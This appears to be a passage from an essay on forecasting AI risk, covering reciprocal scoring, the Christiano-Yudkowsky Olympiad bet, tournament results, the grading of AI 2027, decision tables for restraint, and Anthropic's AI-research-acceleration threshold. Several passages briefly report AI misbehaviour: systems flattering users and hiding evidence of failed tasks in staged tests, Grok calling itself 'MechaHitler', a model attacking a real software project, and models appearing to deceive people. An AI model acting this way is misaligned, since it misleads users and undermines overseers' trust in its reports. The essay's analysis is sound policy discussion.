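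The 5% figure applies only to the questions this small group examined, so someone may find a better question. But the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. Simon and Ehrlich had the same trouble agreeing on a second bet. However, questions about whether their own peers would change their minds were very informative for both groups.

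### Predicting the other team

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that early signs of these risks are "elusive". They propose judging forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's forecasts, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament did this for questions about 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median forecast.

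Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. The hope is that everyone will look for the truth because they expect the other team to look for it.

Suppose three forecasters win a prize if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero without doing any work, or all write 100 million after a quick search. Karger and colleagues show that careful research is the best strategy if everyone knows that at least one person will do it, the prize is large enough, and everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same answer. That last condition is doubtful for AI catastrophe, since both sides of that debate have studied the question carefully and still disagree enormously.

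The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers would be known within a month, such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win a bonus for matching what happened, another could win one for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. But superforecasters are reliable on these questions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rewarding people for matching them would work as well on questions where nobody has had feedback.

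In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement did not keep them from greatly underestimating deaths. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and almost 317,000 had occurred by the end of September.

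Reciprocal scoring can give people a reason to work hard on questions that nobody can score, and it can reveal what careful forecasters expect one another to think. That would help someone who has already decided to defer to them, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a dissenter is right, because it rewards forecasters for predicting the other team's median. If a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects that median to be 1%, she will get the best score by writing 1%.

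The same incentive applies to evidence that the other team is unlikely to have seen. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams help when the dissenter has found something others have overlooked, but not when everyone has read the same arguments about AI and the dissenter thinks the others have judged them badly.

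## What early predictions about AI have shown so far

People who disagree about AI can bet on whether something will happen within a few years, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did in 2022.

### A gold medal in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which top secondary-school students try to solve six hard problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

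The stake was credit as a forecaster, which Christiano measured in bits. Each bit doubles the odds that one forecaster is a better guide than the other:

if an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

if no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Yudkowsky would have lost only about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won, because both he and Christiano expected AI to fail. By this reckoning, someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won, she would have given Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky.

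It takes many bets like this to show which of two forecasters is better. If Yudkowsky's figure were always the right one, he would win about one such bet in six and gain an average of 0.05 bits per bet. Moving the odds in his favour from 1:20 to 20:1 takes about 8.6 bits, or some 170 bets. He could have gained more from this bet by taking a bigger risk. If he had said 64%, he would have gained three bits from the gold medal, but a failure would have lost him 1.4. Christiano suggested that he name a higher figure for this reason, but he stayed at 16%.

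The gold medal is probably less than one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's theory of AI over Christiano's. Christiano pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, when people really want to compare the two men's theories. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% follow from their theories, and that otherwise both theories imply 12%. The gold medal then favours Yudkowsky's theory by 0.124 to 0.116, a ratio of about 1.07. One commenter thought 1.05 was about right.

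Christiano also wrote down beforehand what a gold medal would and would not teach him. It would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his credence in a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman ability, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought it would reveal little about:

- deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems
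- whether extending past trends is a good way to forecast AI, since there was almost no trend to extend
- whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete, since few had invested in proving theorems
- whether companies will invest heavily in economically important kinds of AI before it transforms the world, since proving theorems earns little money

He thought other questions were relevant to these issues, but he and Yudkowsky could not find one they disagreed on. They also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky would also risk serious embarrassment, but found no clean test that would be settled before the end of the world.

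Yudkowsky named some events he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect those either. Yudkowsky also suggested that the world economy might double within four years before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world looked close, which made it hard to settle usefully. When the Olympiad bet was over, one reader admitted they had lost track of which ideas had produced the disagreement.

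### Thirty-eight answers from 2022

The gold medal surprised most other forecasters at least as much as it surprised Christiano. The 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts failed to change each other's minds about existential risk, had included a similar question. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes of four of them.

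| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. A typical one of the four results favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Together, the four would favour them by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined odds are closer to 3 to 1.

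Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

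Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

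This result is humbling for any expert or dissenter who hopes to do better by judgment alone. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule would have predicted an unprecedented catastrophe.

### What a missing correlation can show

The institute also checked whether the participants who made the most accurate short-range predictions were more worried about the long term than the others, or less. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the accuracy scores gave no reason to side with either the worried participants or the sceptics.

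Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure forecasting skill well, so these results don't show that skill and worry are unrelated. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and Maria says 70% on every question while Tom says 60%. Maria is the better forecaster, but Tom still has nearly a one in four chance of scoring better over 38 questions. If the questions overlap so much that they provide only as much information as ten independent ones, his chance is about one in three.

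Luck of this kind pushes a correlation towards zero:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(share of score differences due to skill)

If the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, but skill accounts for only a tenth of the differences in scores, the expected correlation between scores and worry is just 0.095. With the tournament's 169 participants, a study would have about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant link. If skill accounted for half of the differences, the expected correlation would be 0.21, and the chance would be nearly four in five. The null result is some evidence against a strong link, but a modest link could easily have gone undetected.

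The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI, so a person's overall score may be a poor measure of how well they understand AI. Even within one subject, skill at short-range forecasting may not extend to questions about 2100.

More predictions can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't, so this test is lopsided in much the same way as the Olympiad bet.

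### The forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is level 8 and farming level 9. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

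The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the economically useful non-physical tasks in their own jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

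AI nearly reached one of the survey's year-end forecasts before the survey had closed. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

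Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern in forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says he also underestimated progress.

If forecasters keep having to raise their estimates of AI progress, they have probably reacted too cautiously each time. But a few years of surprises from one technology are a single run of luck or error, so they are only moderate evidence that the next surprise will be in the same direction.

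### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next three years. In the story, AI systems take over all the coding at a leading company in 2027 and help build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, by the end of that year.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story with what had happened by early 2026. Measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, and most of the other predictions were roughly on schedule. If that speed continued, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for a slowdown in computing power and hiring, the project predicted that the rise would instead run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

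Individual results varied widely around the average. The authors had expected the best score on a set of software problems to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the speed shown in their published graph, but that graph contained an error. Measured against their model's central forecast, the growth was at 104% of the predicted speed.

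Later that year, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may have come from the choice of predictions, because the authors had dropped some older ones, including the software score that had fallen so far behind. They also admitted some misses. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects, and a survey they had chosen to measure public interest in AI showed no increase.

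These grades are less independent than the Olympiad result, because the authors chose both the measures and how to combine them. But they published the individual predictions, so critics can grade them differently. FutureSearch, a group of forecasters, studied the authors' models in 2025 and expected progress to take longer. A year later, the group wrote that many of the story's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026).

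The authors' expectations moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, but at least two authors moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. The authors also doubted that anyone could be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether the rapid rise they had described would begin in 2027.

### A forecaster's record and a theory's

A correct prediction can support a theory, if the theory made the result more likely, or it can support trust in the person who made the prediction. People often confuse the two. Yudkowsky's success with his Olympiad forecast is a small reason to trust his judgment about AI, but it is hardly evidence that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, since an AI gold medal in 2025 was about as likely whether or not that claim is true.

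Evidence about a forecaster can still affect what someone else believes. Suppose Leila can't assess the arguments about AI and thinks there is an even chance that Yudkowsky is a reliable guide. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if he is and 5% if he isn't, so her overall estimate is 32.5%. Taking the one bit at face value raises that estimate to about 42%, while using the ratio of 1.07 instead raises it by less than one percentage point.

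She would also have to consider Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected some that had gone badly. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a discovery that let a program rapidly improve itself without much computing power.

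Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He acknowledged that he had picked unfavourable examples, so his list can show that Yudkowsky is capable of serious mistakes but not how often he makes them. In reply, one person pointed out that the two clearest failures came from the same early part of Yudkowsky's career.

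The examples also differ in how much they matter to Yudkowsky's theory. The nanotechnology forecast is evidence about his judgment, but an AI could be dangerous whether or not anyone had built tiny machines by 2010. The 2008 debate matters more, because Garfinkel argues that the early case for AI risk relied on a very sudden leap in ability. Large amounts of computing power and data have since been central to progress, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better. People who think disaster doesn't require a sudden leap can accept this and still worry, but they are relying on a different argument.

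Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Garfinkel was using the wrong standard. He thought that opening up a new subject is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that anyone who does it will have a mixed record. In his view, the main reason to defer to someone like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas deserve attention, and a reader can correct for his overconfidence. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought the accuracy of his probabilities was a separate question, because the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

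Each is right about a different use of deference. A student looking for neglected problems may benefit from reading the most original thinkers, even if most of their estimates are wrong. Someone dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs to know whether the risk from AI is nearer 5% or 99%, and a thinker's reputation for good ideas is not enough reason to rely on their estimate.

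Garfinkel later wrote that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He still thought the examples suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Another commenter objected to relying so heavily on track records. The commenter argued that nobody can test the main claims about advanced AI with simple experiments, and that people who ignored the quality of the arguments would be discarding most of their evidence.

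### From ability to catastrophe

Nearly all the predictions with known answers are about what AI can do or how much money it makes. People can grade these every few months, and the results have generally favoured those who expected fast progress.

Predictions about dangerous behaviour are fewer and harder to grade. *AI 2027* described systems that would flatter their users and, in staged tests, hide evidence that they had failed at a task. It also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer occur in ordinary use unless users had encouraged them. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project called this a potential counterexample but was unsure how much it should count, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. The project also admitted that its account of how companies train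 AI systems to follow rules had been an easy prediction, because it was already true when *AI 2027* appeared.

In a 2026 accident at the UK AI Security Institute, a model attacked a real software project, which was a much more serious example of bad behaviour. But without forecasts made beforehand, pessimists can call it a sign of worse to come, and optimists can call it the kind of early warning they had expected.

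The panel has made one prediction about harm that could be tested fairly soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters think that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. It would be little evidence of which of these two groups forecasts better, because their estimates are close. It also need not involve an AI with goals of its own, since forecasters thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

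There are only estimates for catastrophe, which the panel defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel asked for estimates under different assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
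|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' figures are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario in that earlier survey described something close to AGI. If respondents also read the new scenario as close to AGI, the table understates how much safer they would consider a world where AI barely improved.

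The estimates give a rough idea of how far a successful prediction about ability should affect someone's view of catastrophe. Suppose Leila now prefers to follow the panel and thinks that slow progress is three times as likely as rapid progress, ignoring anything in between:

chance of catastrophe by 2100 = 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

She then sees a result that is three times as likely if progress is rapid. The two scenarios become equally likely, and her estimate rises to 6%. Even if she became certain of rapid progress, her estimate would rise only to 10%. So forecasts of AI's abilities can matter a good deal to someone who accepts these figures, but they can't explain most of the difference between people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90%.

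The 2% and the 10% are also untested judgments. A superforecaster who badly underestimated AI's progress could admit the mistake and still think that very capable AI would be safe. Showing that this belief was also wrong would require evidence about how such systems behave, which a higher score in mathematics doesn't provide.

AI systems may soon produce many more forecasts of this kind. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun publishing AI estimates of catastrophic risks. The systems' records raise the same difficulty as the superforecasters' did in 2022. Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how the systems' accuracy declines on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

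## Deciding before the evidence is in

A government deciding this year whether to slow AI development can't wait until 2100 to see whose forecast was best. With no quick test, someone following the principle would lean towards the experts. But the experts disagree about the risk, and even if they agreed that it was 2%, the government would still have to decide what to do about it.

The hiker who is 99% sure his mushroom is edible can leave it in the ground and lose only a snack. The government has no equally safe option, because carrying on as before could be disastrous and stopping would be expensive.

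### A table of losses

Suppose a minister is considering rules that would slow work on the most powerful AI systems for several years. She counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 and the delay, which would postpone new medicines and reduce incomes, as a loss of 20. These figures are invented, and she assumes for now that the rules would certainly work.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
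| Restrain development | 20 | 20 |
| Don't restrain it | 1,000 | 0 |

Here, "danger is real" means that unrestrained development would cause a catastrophe. If she thinks the probability of that is p, she expects to lose 20 with the rules and 1,000 × p without them. The two losses are equal when p is 2%. If p is higher, she should choose the rules, even if she thinks the danger is probably imaginary, just as Anna bought tablets that she expected to fail.

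With other losses, restraint becomes the better choice at this credence:

break-even credence = C / (C + B)

C is the loss from restraint if the danger is not real, and B is the net gain from restraint if the danger is real. In the minister's table, C is 20 and B is 980.

| Change to the minister's assumptions | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| A catastrophe costs 100,000, because it also prevents future generations | 0.02% |
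| Restraint costs 200 | 20% |
| Restraint prevents only one catastrophe in ten, because other countries carry on | 20% |
| Restraint prevents none, because a more careless developer takes the lead | Never |

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance to a world of rapid progress. That chance would easily justify the rules on the minister's first assumptions, but not if restraint cost 200. Two ministers who accept the same forecast can therefore disagree about the policy, and arguing about the forecast won't resolve their disagreement.

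### Precaution at a low credence

People who favour precaution usually argue that the losses are lopsided, because a country that slows AI needlessly can speed up again later, while extinction is permanent. They also argue that very low estimates of the risk are hard to trust. Suppose a careful argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 500 times the original figure.

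But some costs of restraint are irreversible too. If restraint delays a cure by five years, some patients will die who could have been saved. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He has an interest in this conclusion because his company sells AI, but a minister would still have to include that possibility in her table.

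The argument for precaution fails if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, because any credence above zero would then justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. The minister also couldn't use infinite losses to choose a policy. Slowing AI might prevent one extinction, and speeding it up might prevent another, for example by helping to stop a pandemic, so both policies would have infinite expected value.

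### Probabilities without a track record

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using the probabilities at all. They say a forecaster can justify a risk estimate to a sceptic only by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or pointing to their own record. Insurers can count car accidents. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much dust a large one would throw up. There is no comparable set of cases or theory for extinction by AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but it would apply to today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

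Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record could show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score.

This overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance of happening, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. But a forecaster could do well on rare floods and bank failures and still be badly wrong about AI.

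Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument does not depend on whether forecasts can be scored. They hold that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from publishing their AI models, for example, it owes those companies an explanation, and "some forecasters said 3%" is a poor one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

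Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. One reader of the original essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself an untested forecast. The reader added that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

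Another reader asked what the forecasters assume people will do. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth and are certain that a rocket will divert it. The chance of a disaster is close to zero, but only because someone will launch the rocket. A forecast of AI catastrophe may likewise include the precautions forecasters expect. The minister needs to know what the risk would be without her rules, and it could be much higher.

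She doesn't need an exact figure, though, only to know whether her credence is above or below the break-even point. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Even the low end of that range would justify a policy that breaks even at 0.1%, as better protection against the theft of AI models might, while a policy that breaks even at 20% would not be justified even at the high end. The forecasts matter most for policies that break even somewhere in between, so their unreliability does the most harm there. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also urges policymakers to use tools that don't depend on a single probability.

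### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks appears slowly. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little evidence is also risky.

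Waiting may not bring a government closer to an answer. If researchers need 18 months to study how an AI model affects its users, and the developer replaces the model every six months, the model will be three generations old by the time they publish. The committee that studied leaded petrol in 1925 had far too little time, but the petrol didn't change during the study.

There are several choices between acting fully on a theory and doing nothing until someone proves it. One is to take reversible steps. A company that keeps a model private this year can publish it next year, but once it publishes the model, it can't get every copy back. If the minister is unsure, this favours asking the company to wait, though she would still have to count the benefits people lose in the meantime.

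Anthropic took a reversible step in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. A delay like this does little harm if the danger is imaginary, but it is worthwhile only if the company learns or fixes something in those weeks.

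Another choice is to pay for better tests, which are valuable when their results could change the decision. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on these questions with METR, describes the options in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The most informative test of whether an AI could help a novice make a biological weapon would be to let novices try, which nobody should do. Researchers can instead give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the AI's help, but this is slow and expensive. Most testers used quicker tests, such as biology questions that are easier than the real task.

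Failing an easy test of this kind is much more informative than passing it. A model that fails basic questions is very unlikely to be a capable adviser, provided the testers have tried hard to get its best performance, but a model that passes might be dangerous or might only have memorised a textbook. So once models start to pass, the easy tests are no longer reassuring, and developers need tests that take more work to run.

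### Promising to act on a sign

A government or company can also decide now what it will do later. Under what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must delay using or developing the model until certain protections are in place. The ability that triggers the commitment is called a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance of making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then make sure that users can't get such help from the model and that thieves are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

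Two people who disagree about the danger can both accept such a promise. Someone who expects the ability next year thinks the protections will arrive soon, and someone who never expects it thinks the developer will only have to pay for some tests.

Suppose the minister's losses are the same as in the original example, and a warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. She can restrain development now, never, or only if the sign appears.

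| Policy | Expected loss at a credence of 2% | Expected loss at a credence of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain now | 20 | 20 |
| Never restrain | 20 | 100 |
| Wait for a sign that always comes in time | 4 | 14 |
| Wait for a sign that comes too late half the time | 13 | 58 |
| Use an earlier sign, with three times as many false alarms | 8 | 17 |

Waiting for a sign is by far the best policy at a credence of either 2% or 10%, provided the sign comes in time. If half the real warnings come too late, waiting is still better than restraint at 2%, but much worse at 10%. An earlier sign would solve most of this problem but cause more false alarms. Karnofsky recommends something similar, a "buffer" that triggers the promise when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near.

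Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposed a treaty based on such promises, but it met the objection that countries would race to the brink and hope they could stop there.

Someone must also recognise the sign and keep the promise. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people in 2020 would have named AI systems that appear to deceive people among their tripwires, that models have now done this or come close, and that companies should therefore pause. This is a fair challenge to anyone who keeps changing their tripwires. But the paper's author chose the signs after seeing which ones had appeared, so the list can't show what people in 2020 would have agreed to.

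Karnofsky doubted that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought governments would eventually have to enforce them. He also described escape clauses, which would release a company from its promise if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. In 2024, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause if necessary. A critic's essay, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, argues that the company dropped its strongest safety commitment once it became a disadvantage. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

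### Anthropic's threshold

One of the tripwires in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. The first is that the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI, rather than more computing power or other resources, is plausibly responsible.

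On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

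A company that waited for observed proof could easily act too late. Suppose the pace of research starts at its normal level and doubles every year, and the company measures it by averaging the past twelve months. The true pace will be twice the normal level after one year. The average won't reach that level until almost six months later, when the true pace will be 2.8 times normal. The real delay would be longer, since researchers do much of the work behind a model well before anyone can measure what it can do.

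Anthropic has had this problem itself. In its first filing, in October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in the private version of the same report that the overall figure was plausibly above 2. METR read that version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

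Better measurement would not have removed the doubt. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. If Anthropic had to wait until even the lowest estimate reached 2, and the range kept the same proportions, the central estimate would have to rise to about 3.6. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, thought from the public report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

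Acting on expectations avoids this wait, but it makes the decision much harder for outsiders to check. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and saw a lot of private data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Zinner reports that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing did not identify those models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected or when. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forecast is reasonable or what result would show it was wrong.

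They can't learn much from Anthropic's interests either. A company selling shares may want investors to think its research is speeding up, but it also has a legal reason to warn them about every danger it can think of. A promise that depends on expectations is also easy to evade, because a company that didn't want to act could say it expected slower progress, and nobody outside could prove it had broken its word.

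Anthropic could make its expectations easier to check without helping its competitors much. It could give METR dated forecasts for its next few models and let METR publish them a year later, alongside the results. Publication would come too late to help anyone judge the November decision, but it would give them a record to consult the next time Anthropic acted on a forecast.
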